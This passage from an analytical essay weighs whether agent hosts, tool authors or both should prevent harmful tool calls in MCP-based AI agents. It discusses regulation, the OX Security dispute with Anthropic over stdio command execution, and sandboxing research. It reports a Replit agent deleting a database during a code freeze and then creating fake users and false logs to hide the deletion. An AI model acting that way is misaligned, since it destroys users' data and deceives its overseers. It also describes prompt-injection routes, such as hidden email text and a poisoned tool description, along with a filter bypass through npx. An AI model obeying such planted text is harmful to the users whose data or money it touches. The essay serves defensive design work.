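To support their position, they collected 52 publicly reported incidents involving language models and agents, dating from March 2016 to January 2026, and judged whether a layered harness could have stopped each one. They classed 40 as fully preventable and 11 as partly preventable. They attributed only one, involving Meta's CICERO, mainly to the model's own goals. In one incident similar to the drop-database case, an agent from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and then created 4,000 fake users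 and false logs that hid the deletion.

They also examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems. Eleven record tool outputs and nine record file changes, but only two have a documented gate that withholds acceptance until the evidence has been collected: GitHub's Copilot coding agent and OSWorld, a benchmark. Most of the others leave the final check to the user, although they already collect much of what an automatic check would need. Some may have undocumented checks.

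The figure of 40 out of 52 is impressive, but it depends on judgements about what would have happened with a working harness, and that harness may combine filters, sandboxes, monitors and permission gates. The survey also includes chatbot failures that have little to do with tools, beginning with Microsoft's Tay in 2016.

A larger problem is that Ng and colleagues compare the harness with the training of the model and do not ask whether a tool's author could have prevented the same incidents. A database service that required separate approval for deletions might also have stopped Replit's agent. The survey is decent evidence that hosts could prevent a great deal, but it is not a reason to excuse tool authors. Ng and colleagues also acknowledge a limit of evidence gates. These can expose a false report of success, but saving the database requires a check before the deletion.

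### A European duty to check components

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for hardware and software products on the EU market, contains a version of the integrator's duty. Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they integrate third-party components, so that the components don't compromise the product's cybersecurity. This includes free open-source components that nobody supplies commercially, and whose authors therefore have no manufacturer's duties under the Act. Many hobbyists' tools are probably components of this kind, which would leave the integrator as the only party with a legal duty to check them.

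The right amount of diligence depends on the risk. The Act's recital 34 suggests checking whether the component carries the CE marking, its manufacturer's declaration that it meets EU rules. An integrator can also look at the component's history of security updates, search public databases for known vulnerabilities or run extra security tests. Article 13(6) requires an integrator that finds a vulnerability to tell whoever maintains the component, deal with the problem in its own product and share any fix it has written. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), commenting on the European Commission's guidance, adds that integrating an open-source component does not make a manufacturer responsible for that component's own compliance. The finished product still has to comply as a whole.

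Article 13 does not apply until 11 December 2027. A host already on the market by then is exempt until its maker substantially modifies it. A new feature that increases the security risk can count as such a modification, so a host under active development is unlikely to stay exempt for long. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The reporting duties in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026, including to older products. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a manufacturer must report a vulnerability in a third-party component only if somebody has exploited it in the manufacturer's own product.

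Whether a host falls under the Act depends on how people get it and whether anyone makes money from it. The table applies the Act's definitions and Orrick's account of the non-binding guidance to common kinds of host.

| Kind of host | Under the Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant or desktop application that a company sells for download | Very probably | Users install it, and the supply is commercial |
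| A downloaded application that needs its maker's cloud service to work | Very probably, including the cloud part | The Act treats such remote processing as part of the product |
| A chat service that runs entirely on its provider's computers | Generally not | Users get access to a service and install nothing |
| A free open-source host that nobody monetises | No | The supply is not commercial |
| A free development kit from a company that sells access to its models | Uncertain | Giving software away in order to monetise other services can count as commercial |
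| An agent that a company builds only for its own staff | Probably not | The company does not supply it to anyone |

The due-diligence duty probably doesn't cover a server that the user adds after installation. Recital 34 refers to components that a manufacturer integrates during design and development, which includes a server bundled with the host but not one the user connects a year later. The host's maker still has to consider later additions in its risk assessment, because Article 13(3) requires that assessment to cover reasonably foreseeable use, and connecting new servers is what an MCP host is for.

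Remote tools raise a similar question. According to Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ*, a compliance vendor's summary, the Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 treated another company's online service much like a third-party component if the product needs it for one of its functions. Other outside systems may count only as external dependencies. The manufacturer must still assess the risks and reduce them through measures in its own product, according to Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Integrated Components and Dependencies*. A confirmation prompt could be one such measure.

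The Act supports the host view less strongly than it may appear to. First, a company that sells a tool as a separate product for installation is also a manufacturer, with the same duties for that tool. Second, the Act is about cybersecurity. A host that lets an attacker's email trigger a deletion has a security weakness, but it's less clear that a host has one if the model misreads its task and deletes the wrong database.

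### Unreadable code and unfinished hosts

Critics of a host duty can object that an integrator can't inspect the code of a remote server, whose operator may change it overnight. Supporters usually reply that the integrator doesn't have to know what the code does if the integrator controls what the code can reach. For example, the integrator can connect the database server through an account without permission to drop anything, which works however careless or hostile the author is. The checks in recital 34 don't require access to source code either, though a check is poor evidence about code that has changed since.

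Restricting access works less well when the user sometimes wants to delete a database. The host then has to ask for confirmation before each deletion, so it needs to know which calls delete things. If it doesn't trust the labels, it has to ask about every call, including weather queries, and people who see that many prompts may well stop reading them. A carmaker can't see inside most of its chips either, but the supplier gives it a safety manual. A rule that put the whole duty on the host wouldn't require tool authors to give integrators similar information.

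The integrator is also not always easy to identify. Two of the four hosts that Yao and colleagues listed, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel, are development kits. A kit's maker can fairly argue that it doesn't know whether the finished application will have a screen, or even a user, and that the application's builder should add the prompt. The builder may assume that the kit already includes the prompt, or leave it to the customer who deploys the application. Under Burgess's principle, each of them could pass the duty downstream.

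One approach places the duty on whoever supplies the finished product. The Cyber Resilience Act does roughly this by treating an integrator as a manufacturer who must check the kit as one of the product's components. The Act leaves out agents that companies build for themselves and many that run only as online services.

Changing the default would reach those as well. The kit could refuse potentially destructive calls until the builder either supplies a way to ask someone for confirmation or deliberately turns the check off. Some builders would turn it off to get a demonstration working and forget to turn it back on. But the kit's maker could set this default without knowing anything about the application, and a builder who had never thought about confirmation would discover the need for it during testing, when the agent refused to delete something.

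## The view that tool authors should make tools safe in any host

The drop-database tool's author could have prevented the loss with a few lines of code, without changes to any host. The author also knew more about what the tool does than any host could, which is the main reason to make tool authors responsible for safety.

A repair by the author also reaches many people at once. If the tool runs on the author's server, one update protects the users of every host the same day. If people install the tool on their own machines, they have to update it, but the author still makes only one repair, and coding assistants and chat applications don't each need a separate one. A safeguard inside the tool also keeps working when an integrator, who may be an ordinary user, hasn't set up any prompts.

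In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its counterparts in several other countries urged something similar on software makers, under the name "secure by design". They asked makers to take responsibility for their customers' security and to ship products with the safe settings already on. They also suggested replacing hardening guides, which explain how to make a product safe, with "loosening guides", which explain what a customer risks by turning a protection off. A deletion tool built this way would ship with its confirmation step on, and an integrator who didn't want it would have to turn it off. The agencies were addressing software manufacturers, so the principle applies more naturally to PayPal's tools than to a hobbyist's.

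### What an author can build into a tool

Narrow permissions limit the damage when other safeguards fail. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that a server begin with permission for low-risk operations only, such as reading. When the agent first attempts something more powerful, the server rejects the call and specifies the extra permission needed, which the host must then obtain. If an agent only reads a database, neither the agent nor a thief who steals the access token, the digital key that the host presents with its calls, can delete it. Users are interrupted whenever the agent needs more permissions. Tool authors can bundle related permissions to reduce the interruptions, but people tend to turn down a request that lists too many.

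Tool authors can influence which permissions a host requests. If the server's first reply doesn't specify the permissions a host needs, the host requests every permission the server lists, because a general-purpose host isn't built with enough information about databases or payments to choose among them. If the author lists every possible permission, agents may therefore receive all of them.

With a preview, the tool responds to a deletion request by listing what it would delete, and it deletes only after a second call. This helps when the model has misread its task, since the list may show that the "test" database holds two million customer records. It helps much less against prompt injection unless a person sees the preview, since the model can make the second call itself. Every deletion also takes two steps, and the tool has to check that nothing changed between them, or it will also delete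 any file added after the preview.

Delayed deletion protects people even when nobody is watching. Amazon Web Services, for example, waits at least seven days before deleting a customer's encryption key. The drop-database tool could hide a database for a week before erasing it, which would give its owner time to notice, whatever caused the deletion. The owner pays for a week's storage, and the delay may be unacceptable to somebody who has to erase personal data immediately. The agent must also have no way to skip the wait, or an attacker will plant an instruction to skip it. Payments and emails are harder to delay, since people usually expect them to arrive promptly.

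A limit on amounts makes a bad payment smaller but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a payment tool allows at most €200 per payment. An agent under an attacker's control could still make 50 payments and lose €10,000. If the tool also caps the daily total at €500, the attacker can take at most €500 a day. The drawback is that a user who wants to buy a €900 laptop has to raise the limits first, somewhere the agent can't reach.

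Finally, the tool can refuse a dangerous call when no person can be asked. This prevents deletions and payments that nobody approved, including those triggered by a planted email. But it also blocks deletions and payments the user wants on that host, and an agent working overnight may leave its job half done. A refusal also stops only calls to that tool, so an agent that can run commands on the database directly may try that next.

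### OX Security and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute arose over whether Anthropic should fix a danger in its development kits or leave it to integrators. Anthropic, the AI company that created MCP, wrote the kits for people building hosts and servers. The kits aren't tools in the sense used here, but their makers are in a similar position to a tool's author, because they write a part once and thousands of integrators they have never met build on it.

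An MCP server can run on the same machine as the host. The host starts it by running a command from its configuration, then exchanges text with it through standard input and output (stdio). The kits run whatever command they receive. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the kit reports an error only after the command has run. This does little harm when users write their own configurations, but it is dangerous when a web application lets strangers fill in the command or when a prompt injection leads a coding assistant to change its own configuration file.

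The security firm OX Security published its findings on 15 April 2026, after more than 30 private reports to affected projects. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes running commands on six live commercial platforms and estimates that the flaw affects software with more than 150 million downloads, over 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable installations in all. According to The Hacker News (2026), others had independently reported vulnerabilities with the same cause over the previous year, in products including LibreChat and the code editor Cursor.

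The six break-ins are better evidence than the estimates. OX extrapolated the figure of 200,000 servers from the 7,000 it found, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. The download total probably combines three figures that appear in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*: 73 million for Anthropic's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP. FastMCP depends on Anthropic's kit, so one installation can count twice. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, took the findings seriously enough to audit his own company's server, but thought the headline suggested a broader flaw than OX had found.

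OX wanted Anthropic to make four changes. They are listed here as described by flyingpenguin, a blog whose author promotes his own security product. The weak points did not come from OX.

| Proposal | What it would achieve | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Run only commands defined in advance in a manifest, a fixed list | Text from a stranger could not become a command | Somebody still has to control who can edit the list |
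| Allow only approved programs by default | The kit would block high-risk programs, such as command shells | An approved program may be able to run others |
| Require a "dangerous mode" setting for commands with changeable parts | Developers would have to notice the risk, and reviewers could search for the setting | Developers may switch it on without much thought |
| Have marketplaces require security manifests signed by verified developers | Attackers would find it harder to distribute malicious servers | It does nothing about a command that a stranger types into a web form |

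SecurityWeek's *'By Design' Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* describes the first two differently, as ending unfiltered stdio connections and sandboxing the commands.

Anthropic declined to change the design. OX reported that the company called the behaviour "expected" and considered input checking the developer's job. In a longer reply to OX, quoted by Flyingpenguin, Anthropic wrote that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". Anthropic made no separate public statement and didn't answer VentureBeat's questions. The MCP project's security policy takes a similar position. As Model Context Protocol summarises it, a malicious local server can already run any code because the user has started it. The stdio connection "is not a sandbox", and anyone who wants to run a server with fewer privileges has to isolate it. By the time OX approached Anthropic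 in January 2026, the company had donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body, as Tom's Hardware reported, so the protocol was no longer formally its own.

The defence is stronger than OX's language suggests. Stdio exists to launch a program that somebody has chosen, and anyone who can edit the configuration already has authority to run programs on that machine. Restricting what a host could launch through the protocol would either break legitimate servers or move the danger into the programs still allowed. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports that the security company ARMO also argued that starting a local server is no more dangerous than installing a software package, which developers do routinely.

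This is convincing for someone who sets up a server on a laptop, but much less so for a web application, where a stranger may be typing the command. There the defence relies on developers to filter the input, and CSO Online's *RCE by design* reports that OX found few who had tried. Flowise, a program for building AI agents, did try, by accepting only certain commands and stripping out special characters. But one of the accepted commands was npx, which runs JavaScript packages and has an option for running any other command, so OX got through the filter in a single step.

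Flowise's failure is a problem for Anthropic's position, since a developer did what the company expected of developers and it wasn't enough. It is also a problem for OX's second proposal. An official list of approved programs would probably have to include npx, because many MCP servers start through it, and the list would then have the same vulnerability unless it also restricted npx's options.

The "dangerous mode" setting is easier to defend. In *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told bdtechtalks that the kits could block arbitrary commands by default and let developers enable them with a plainly worded flag. With the flag set, stdio could still launch every program it can today, so the argument from the feature's purpose doesn't apply. Existing applications would stop working after an update until their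 developers added the flag. That is a real drawback, but a small one compared with a stranger running commands on a company's server.

Anthropic did revise its security policy nine days after OX first made contact, advising caution with stdio. Carter Rees, an AI executive, credited the company for this in an interview with VentureBeat but added that "guidance is not an architectural control". As of 1 May 2026 the design had not changed. The MCP project's current guidance still calls stdio "not inherently vulnerable" and makes hosts responsible for using it safely. It requires a host that offers one-click installation of local servers to show the user the full command, warn that it runs code, and wait for approval. That would help the owner of the laptop but not the web application. According to Model Context Protocol, the project's Security Interest Group also covers the isolation of local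 servers and ways for hosts to verify what they launch, but its role is to pass proposals to the groups that can act on them. The July 2026 revision of the protocol may have moved further from what OX wanted. Kale (2026), drawing on two years of building agent systems, writes in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision shifts enforcement from the protocol to developers and the systems they run.

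### Unknown deployments, broken tools and repeated questions

An author who has never seen a deployment will get some settings wrong. A limit of ten deletions an hour is sensible for family photos but too low for a company clearing out temporary files. LangFlow, another program for building AI workflows, was meant for local use, yet OX found 915 copies of it on the open Internet. Some authors deal with this by stating what they haven't tried to protect against. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server*, which covers a server for a store of passwords and keys, excludes the inherent vulnerabilities of AI models and recommends keeping the server reachable only from the local machine. That is honest, but somebody else must then deal with those vulnerabilities, which arguably include prompt injection.

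Supporters of author-side safety can reply that most safeguards don't depend on the deployment. A seven-day delay before deletion protects a bank's database as well as a hobbyist's, and the author doesn't have to guess whether the user wanted the deletion. Where the right limit varies, the author can choose a cautious one and let the integrator raise it.

Refusal is harder to defend. By default, hosts such as Cline and LibreChat can't relay a tool's question to the user, and a tool that refuses to delete on them may lose users to a rival that deletes without asking. It will also refuse when the host itself has just asked the user, because the author's server can't detect that. An author can avoid much of this by making the tool refuse only irreversible deletions. The drop-database tool could ask and then delete at once on hosts that can relay questions, and hide the database for a week on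 all others. For unattended work, the operator could authorise some deletions beforehand, such as those of databases whose names begin with "test".

Users may still have to confirm an action twice if the host has its own confirmation prompt. The tool's prompt is worth showing if it adds information the host didn't have, such as that the last backup is three months old. If it only repeats "Are you sure?", people will learn to click through both prompts. A tool author could let the integrator turn off the tool's prompt, provided that the model can't change the setting and the integrator has checked that the host's prompt appears.

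Many tool authors also can't do this job well, and even well-known ones make mistakes. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, a French government agency and an Indonesian city each fixed the same flaw in their own MCP servers. The flaw, server-side request forgery, lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses, possibly inside a private network. Repairs can also be slow. Matthews (2026) reported in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that, according to researchers at Alt Security, developers had fixed five flaws the firm had publicly identified in MCP-based software, but many of the dozens it had reported privately were still unfixed.

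Five separate repairs of one flaw suggest that some safeguards belong in the libraries that authors use to build their tools. ExMCP, a library for the Elixir programming language, has a related protection on by default, so it covers even developers who have never heard of request forgery. When software built with ExMCP sends a request to a site that the developer hasn't declared, the library removes any passwords or keys and requires consent before the request goes out.

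## The view that duties should follow declared and checked assumptions

Neither the host nor the tool's author has all the information that matters to a deletion. A third way of dividing the duties therefore follows the procedure that carmakers and suppliers use for a safety element out of context (SEooC). The author declares what the tool does and what it needs from a host. The integrator's host verifies that it can meet each need and continues to meet it while the tool is in use. If it cannot do both, it refuses the tool.

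In the drop-database case, the author would have had to publish one extra line stating that the tool needs a host that can relay a question to the user. A host without that ability would then have withheld the tool from the model, and the database would not have been dropped, even though the author and the integrator had never been in contact.

The main argument for this arrangement is that nobody gets a duty they can't carry out. The author answers for statements about the tool and the integrator for statements about the host, so integrators don't have to guess which calls are destructive and authors don't have to guess how strangers will deploy their tools.

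Declarations also take far less work than testing every combination. For Stein's 19,388 public MCP servers and, say, 100 hosts, testing every pairing would take about 1.9 million tests. With declarations, tool authors would write 19,388 lists of what their tools need, integrators would write 100 lists of what their hosts provide, and a program could compare any tool's list with any host's. Somebody would still have to test that the lists are true, but a host's maker could test its approval prompt once for all the tools that rely on it and repeat the test only when the host changes.

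ISO wrote the SEooC procedure for car parts, so applying it to agent tools is an extrapolation. The following hypothetical example shows how it could work.

### A safety manual for a tool that deletes customer records

Suppose a software company runs customer databases for shops and offers a tool that lets an AI agent permanently delete one customer's record. The company doesn't know which agents will call the tool, or why. Its safety manual first explains that each successful call deletes the record whose number is in the call, including the order history, and that the tool can't undo this. The manual then lists four assumptions of use.

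| Assumption of use | Author's evidence | Host's test | Response if unmet | Who is at fault if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person sees the customer's name and number and approves each deletion | Tests showing that a call deletes the numbered record and no other | Call the tool on a dummy record and decline; the record must survive | Don't offer the tool to the model | The integrator, if a call goes out without approval; the author, if the tool deletes a different record |
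| A backup less than 24 hours old exists, out of the agent's reach | A trial in which the manual's instructions restored deleted records in full | Restore a dummy record, and check the backup's age before each call | Make a backup first, or refuse the call | The integrator, if the backup is missing or too old; the author, if the instructions don't work |
| The access token covers only the customer whose request the agent is handling | Tests showing that the server rejects the token for any other customer | Use one dummy customer's token to try to delete another | Refuse the call | The integrator, if the token covers everybody; the author, if the server accepts the wrong token |
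| The host logs every call, approval and result where the agent can't edit them | Tests showing that the server returns a receipt number for each deletion and an error for each failure | Delete a dummy record, find the receipt in the log, and try to alter the entry as the agent | Refuse the tool, unless another log does the same job | The integrator, if an entry is missing; the author, if the server reports a result wrongly |

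The tool author can't prove that somebody in a shop will read a prompt, so the author's evidence covers the tool behaviour that each precaution depends on. Approving one deletion, for example, protects nobody if the tool may delete another record. "At fault" means only that a party didn't do its part, which doesn't settle who pays. Without the log, the shop and the software company may never find out which of the other assumptions failed, though the log itself doesn't prevent any harm.

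A help-desk application might satisfy all four as follows. When the shop's administrator connects the server, the host runs its tests on dummy records. Later Ana, customer 1042, asks the shop to erase her data, and an employee passes the request to the agent. The host obtains a token for customer 1042, finds that the last backup is six hours old, and shows the employee Ana's name and number. The employee approves, the server deletes the record, and the host logs the receipt.

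Suppose Ana's email also contains hidden text instructing the agent to delete customer 1043, and the model tries to do so. The prompt shows a name the employee doesn't recognise, and an attentive employee declines. If the employee clicks "approve" without reading, the server rejects the call because the token covers only customer 1042. If the integrator has also been careless with the token, the shop can still restore the record from the backup, losing at most a day's changes. These precautions fail for different reasons, so one careless click isn't enough to lose a record.

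A second host runs overnight to clear out closed accounts. It passes the tests for the backup, the token and the log, but nobody is available to approve its actions. The manual requires approval, so the host withholds the tool and shows the operator the reason. It loses no records, but it also clears out no accounts. An operator in a hurry might write a script that approves everything. The server couldn't distinguish the script's approvals from a person's, but the operator would have broken a written assumption and would clearly be at fault.

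A better manual would include a more limited tool for hosts that satisfy fewer assumptions, as with Šljivo and colleagues' weak contracts. This tool could hide a record for 30 days, and it would need no prior approval because the shop can reverse its effect. The overnight host could hide the closed accounts, and an employee could approve the permanent deletions in the morning.

A manual has no effect on a host that doesn't read it, so the author still needs a safeguard in the code, such as leaving the deletion tool off the server's list until the host has confirmed all four assumptions. The server can't verify the confirmation, but if it is false, the integrator has made a specific false statement, whereas in the drop-database case nobody had stated anything.

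Like car suppliers, tool authors could abuse the manual by assuming too much, for example that "the host ensures that every deletion is correct". One remedy is to accept only assumptions that come with a test the integrator can run. This would rule out the deletion assumption, because an integrator can test whether a prompt appears but not whether every future deletion will be correct.

### Hints, contracts and unstated needs

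The Model Context Protocol maintainers suggest in their post on annotations asking of any proposed label, "Is it a hint or a contract?" A hint informs a decision and should still be useful if some servers get it wrong. If safety depends on the label being true, the proposal needs a contract, and something other than the label must enforce it. For example, a false read-only label does little harm if a host uses it only to choose an icon, but the user may lose files if the host uses it to skip an approval prompt.

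The maintainers would place contracts in the authorisation layer (which determines what a token permits), the transport (which carries the messages) or the runtime (where the software runs). Anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should use network controls or a sandbox. In the car industry, by contrast, assume-guarantee contracts are statements for engineers to prove. By the maintainers' test, the deletion tool's manual is only a set of hints. The authorisation layer has to enforce the limit on the token, and the host's runtime has to enforce approval and logging. The backup depends on whoever operates the database, which may be outside the protocol.

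The present annotations can't express the manual's assumptions even as hints, because all four describe the tool. If an author labels a tool destructive, one host's maker may conclude that a person should approve each call, while another may decide that a log entry is enough. No annotation lets the author state that approval is necessary, how recent the backup must be, or how narrow the token's permissions must be. The author can write all this in the tool's description, but the host passes the description to the model, which can't reliably enforce it.

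The protocol has half of the matching process, since a host declares whether it can relay a server's questions. But no annotation lets an author state in advance that a tool depends on those questions.

Tool authors could experiment without waiting for a new standard. Each tool's entry has a metadata field, "_meta", where anyone can add their own keys, and the maintainers recommend using it to try out ideas before proposing them formally. An organisation that runs both the server and the host could publish its assumptions there and program the host to check them. Off-the-shelf hosts would ignore the unfamiliar keys, so this wouldn't have helped with the drop-database tool.

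When annotations were first being discussed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a host could use a flag that it couldn't trust. This is less of a problem for declared needs. A server that falsely claims to be read-only may escape an approval prompt, but one that falsely claims to need approval only causes an unnecessary prompt. A host can therefore act on an unknown server's declared needs at little risk. It can't conclude anything from a missing declaration, because careless and dishonest authors will both leave things out, so it needs cautious defaults for tools that don't declare their needs.

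### AgentBound: permissions that a sandbox enforces

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) already enforces one kind of declaration in a working system, covering an MCP server's access to the computer and network around it. It adapts the permission system of Android phones. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the general capabilities it needs, such as reading files, connecting to the network or running commands. When the server starts, the user turns these into specific permissions, such as reading one folder or contacting one web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, a closed environment that blocks everything else. If the agent requests a permission that the manifest doesn't cover, AgentBound stops the run. The server's code doesn't have to change.

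Existing servers had no such manifests, so the researchers used language models to write them from the code and documentation of 296 popular servers. About 83% of the servers needed outgoing network access and 74% needed to read files. The researchers sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review, and 71 received no reply. Of the rest, 4 were still under discussion, and developers accepted 17 and rejected 4, which gives the reported accuracy of 80.9%. Many developers may not have replied because the requests were unsolicited and machine-written, but tool authors would have to review such files routinely if manifests became their duty.

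The generated manifests seem to miss some capabilities, although the researchers counted them as perfectly complete because none of the developers pointed out an omission. In a closer check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and the generated versions matched on 787 of 816 entries, or about 96%. Of the 29 mismatches, 23 were capabilities that the generated manifest had left out. Omissions are the safer kind of error because the container blocks whatever the manifest leaves out, so the server stops working properly instead of gaining access it shouldn't have.

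The researchers wrote a malicious server designed to steal the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers. Without AgentBound, the server read the key and sent it out. With only the network blocked, the server could read the key but not send it, and in the full sandbox it couldn't read the key at all. AgentBound also stopped two servers that secretly switched to an attacker's web address. In a public set of ten deliberately vulnerable servers, AgentBound stopped the attacks on six and failed on three. The tenth combined several attacks, and AgentBound could stop only some of them. AgentBound added a few hundred milliseconds to server startup and an average of 0.6 milliseconds or less to each operation afterwards.

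The failures matter more for the deletion tool. The description of one malicious server, supposedly for telling the time, instructed the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made with another tool. The payments were permitted, so the container had nothing to block. Another server was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input. The server needed database access to work, so AgentBound let the commands through.

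The customer-record tool would have the same limit. Its manifest would request network access, the user would permit the database's address, and the container would then allow every deletion, whether or not a person had approved it. AgentBound has a permission for deleting files but none for deleting records in a remote database. Adding permissions would only partly help, because a permission limits what the server may do, while most of the safety manual concerns what the host must do, such as asking a person and keeping a log. Of the four assumptions, only the one about the token resembles a permission. AgentBound is good evidence that a host can enforce declared access with little overhead, but it doesn't test the other three assumptions.

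### ECM Contracts: compatibility checks for robot modules

*ECM Contracts* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of declarations, though for robots. Developers often assemble a robot's software from modules that strangers published, such as one for navigation and one for grasping. Two modules may exchange messages in the right format and still fail to work together, for example because one measures positions from the robot's base and the other from its camera.

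Under the proposal, each module comes with a contract in six parts: its inputs and outputs, the conditions under which it works, the resources it needs, the permissions it needs, how it recovers from failure, and which versions of other software it works with. The design includes checks of these contracts at installation, before a call, when modules are combined, and before an upgrade. Each check has four possible outcomes: accept, accept with conditions, reject, or send for review or migration. "Accept with conditions" would suit the overnight host, which could hide records but not delete them.

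The upgrade check catches changes that a single test at connection would miss. In the researchers' example, a new version of a grasping module takes the same inputs but now needs a graphics processor, so a check of the message formats alone would let it through. An update to the tool that hides records could shorten the period for restoring them from 30 days to one without changing the tool's name or inputs. A host that had accepted the tool because its effect was reversible would need to check again.

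Qin and colleagues tested their checker on bugs that other people had documented in the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework for robot software. They finalized the checker's rules in advance, reconstructed each module's contract from its published interface, and counted a prediction only if the checker also identified the right kind of fault. It predicted 10 of 32 failures in one collection and 10 of 16 in another. The best of the conventional checks, which examine message formats, delivery settings or version numbers, predicted 2 and 3 respectively.

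The checker raised no false alarms on 16 combinations from which the researchers had removed the mismatch. It wrongly rejected one of six real repaired versions. The 32 bugs came from a collection of 221, most of which the researchers had excluded, largely because comparing interfaces could not reveal them. The results therefore show how many mismatches such contracts could catch, not how many failures of all kinds. The checker still missed two thirds of the selected bugs in the larger collection.

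Most of its advantage came from conflicts over resources and from documented changes between versions. In a simulation of one predicted conflict, a robot moved at least 37 centimetres in four seconds when one program steered it, and at most 8 centimetres when two programs competed for control.

The evidence is weak for permissions and recovery, which matter for agent tools because they cover approving deletions and making backups. The collections contained no documented permission failure to test, and the checker predicted neither of the two recovery failures in the second collection. Qin and colleagues call both parts forward-looking and justify them from safety standards instead of measured results. They also assume that every declaration is truthful.

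### Too many possible uses

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), a paper by safety researchers at the University of York, applies the SEooC idea to AI models rather than tools. It compares traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product where people will use it, with the work of frontier AI developers, who assess a model's general capabilities. It finds the analysis of an SEooC similar in concept to evals, the tests that developers run on such models, since both assess something before its eventual use is known.

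They recommend the SEooC with reservations. In their experience the analysis is "difficult" because it has to cover every way customers might use the part. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit one motor to each wheel, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel, or drive only the rear wheels with one or two motors. Analysing all these layouts was more complex than analysing an actual design.

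Context can also change which precaution matters most. A humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on the force it uses near frail people. McDermid and colleagues suggest that in a factory, the most important precaution for the same robot may be a way to disable its autonomy before maintenance staff approach.

They don't discuss tools that agents call, so this part is again an extrapolation. The deletion tool's author can answer the objection without analysing every reason an agent might have for deleting a record, which would be harder than analysing the motor's handful of layouts. The assumptions can exclude situations the author hasn't analysed, and a tool that deletes one record per call has few effects to consider. A tool that runs any command on a computer is much harder to cover, because its effects depend almost entirely on the command. Authors who want a short manual would have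 a reason to offer several narrow tools instead.

An author can only exclude a situation they have thought of. Suppose that after a data leak, 5,000 customers ask a shop to erase their records on the same day. The host shows 5,000 approval prompts, and by the fiftieth the employee is approving them without reading. Every assumption in the manual formally holds, but the approvals no longer protect anyone. An author who imagined requests arriving one at a time would not have limited approvals per hour. The integrator is more likely to notice the problem because they can see how many prompts the employee is getting.

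### Written agreements under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes a duty that resembles part of this arrangement. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applications, and any third party that supplies tools, services or components for it to make a written agreement. Under Article 25(4), the agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

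A shop's customer-service agent would probably not be high-risk. But if a recruitment company built the same deletion tool into a system that screens applicants, the tool's supplier could need an agreement.

The nearest equivalent in the car industry is the development interface agreement, which a carmaker and a supplier make when they know each other.

| Matter | Development interface agreement | Article 25(4) agreement |
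|---|---|---|
| Timing | Usually before the supplier develops the part | Can concern a product that already exists |
| Content | Divides the safety work, names safety managers and sets safety targets | Specifies what the supplier provides so that its customer can comply |
| Direction | Both companies take on tasks and exchange documents | Mainly from the supplier to the provider |
| Enforcement | Mostly through contracts and safety assessments | Authorities can impose fines |
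| Unknown customers | The supplier can use the SEooC procedure and a safety manual instead | No equivalent procedure |

The last row creates a problem for agents. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) considers a high-risk agent that calls outside web services while it runs. The provider may find it very hard to get a written agreement from each service, and a service's operator may not know that a high-risk system is using the service.

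Schnurr recommends limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider for the high-risk system. Each of them would collect information from its own suppliers and pass it on. A supplier could also rule out high-risk use in its terms, but the exclusion wouldn't protect a supplier that had marketed its product for such use or knowingly accepted such use under a contract. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, in a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple and Microsoft, and large suppliers would benefit from a narrower duty. The practical point is still sound, because a supplier can't sign an agreement with a customer it doesn't know about.

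If regulators follow this recommendation, many tools that an agent finds at run time will fall outside Article 25(4). The provider must still meet its own duties under the Act, so a cautious provider might allow only tools whose authors have signed an agreement.

Schnurr also wants to limit what providers can request. A supplier would have to give only the information that the provider needs for a specific duty, and would have to give more if its product has a greater effect on the system's risks. Suppliers could publish general information once for everyone and share sensitive details, such as test procedures, under a confidentiality agreement. A public safety manual would fit this scheme well and would spare the deletion tool's author from answering the same questions for every customer.

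Article 25(4) exempts third parties that make tools or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence, unless what they supply is a general-purpose AI model. A hobbyist who publishes an MCP server's code under such a licence is therefore exempt. Offering something free of charge isn't enough, and Schnurr notes that free web services typically don't have an open-source licence. When a tool is exempt, the provider has to identify its risks without the help that Article 25(4) could otherwise require from the tool's author.

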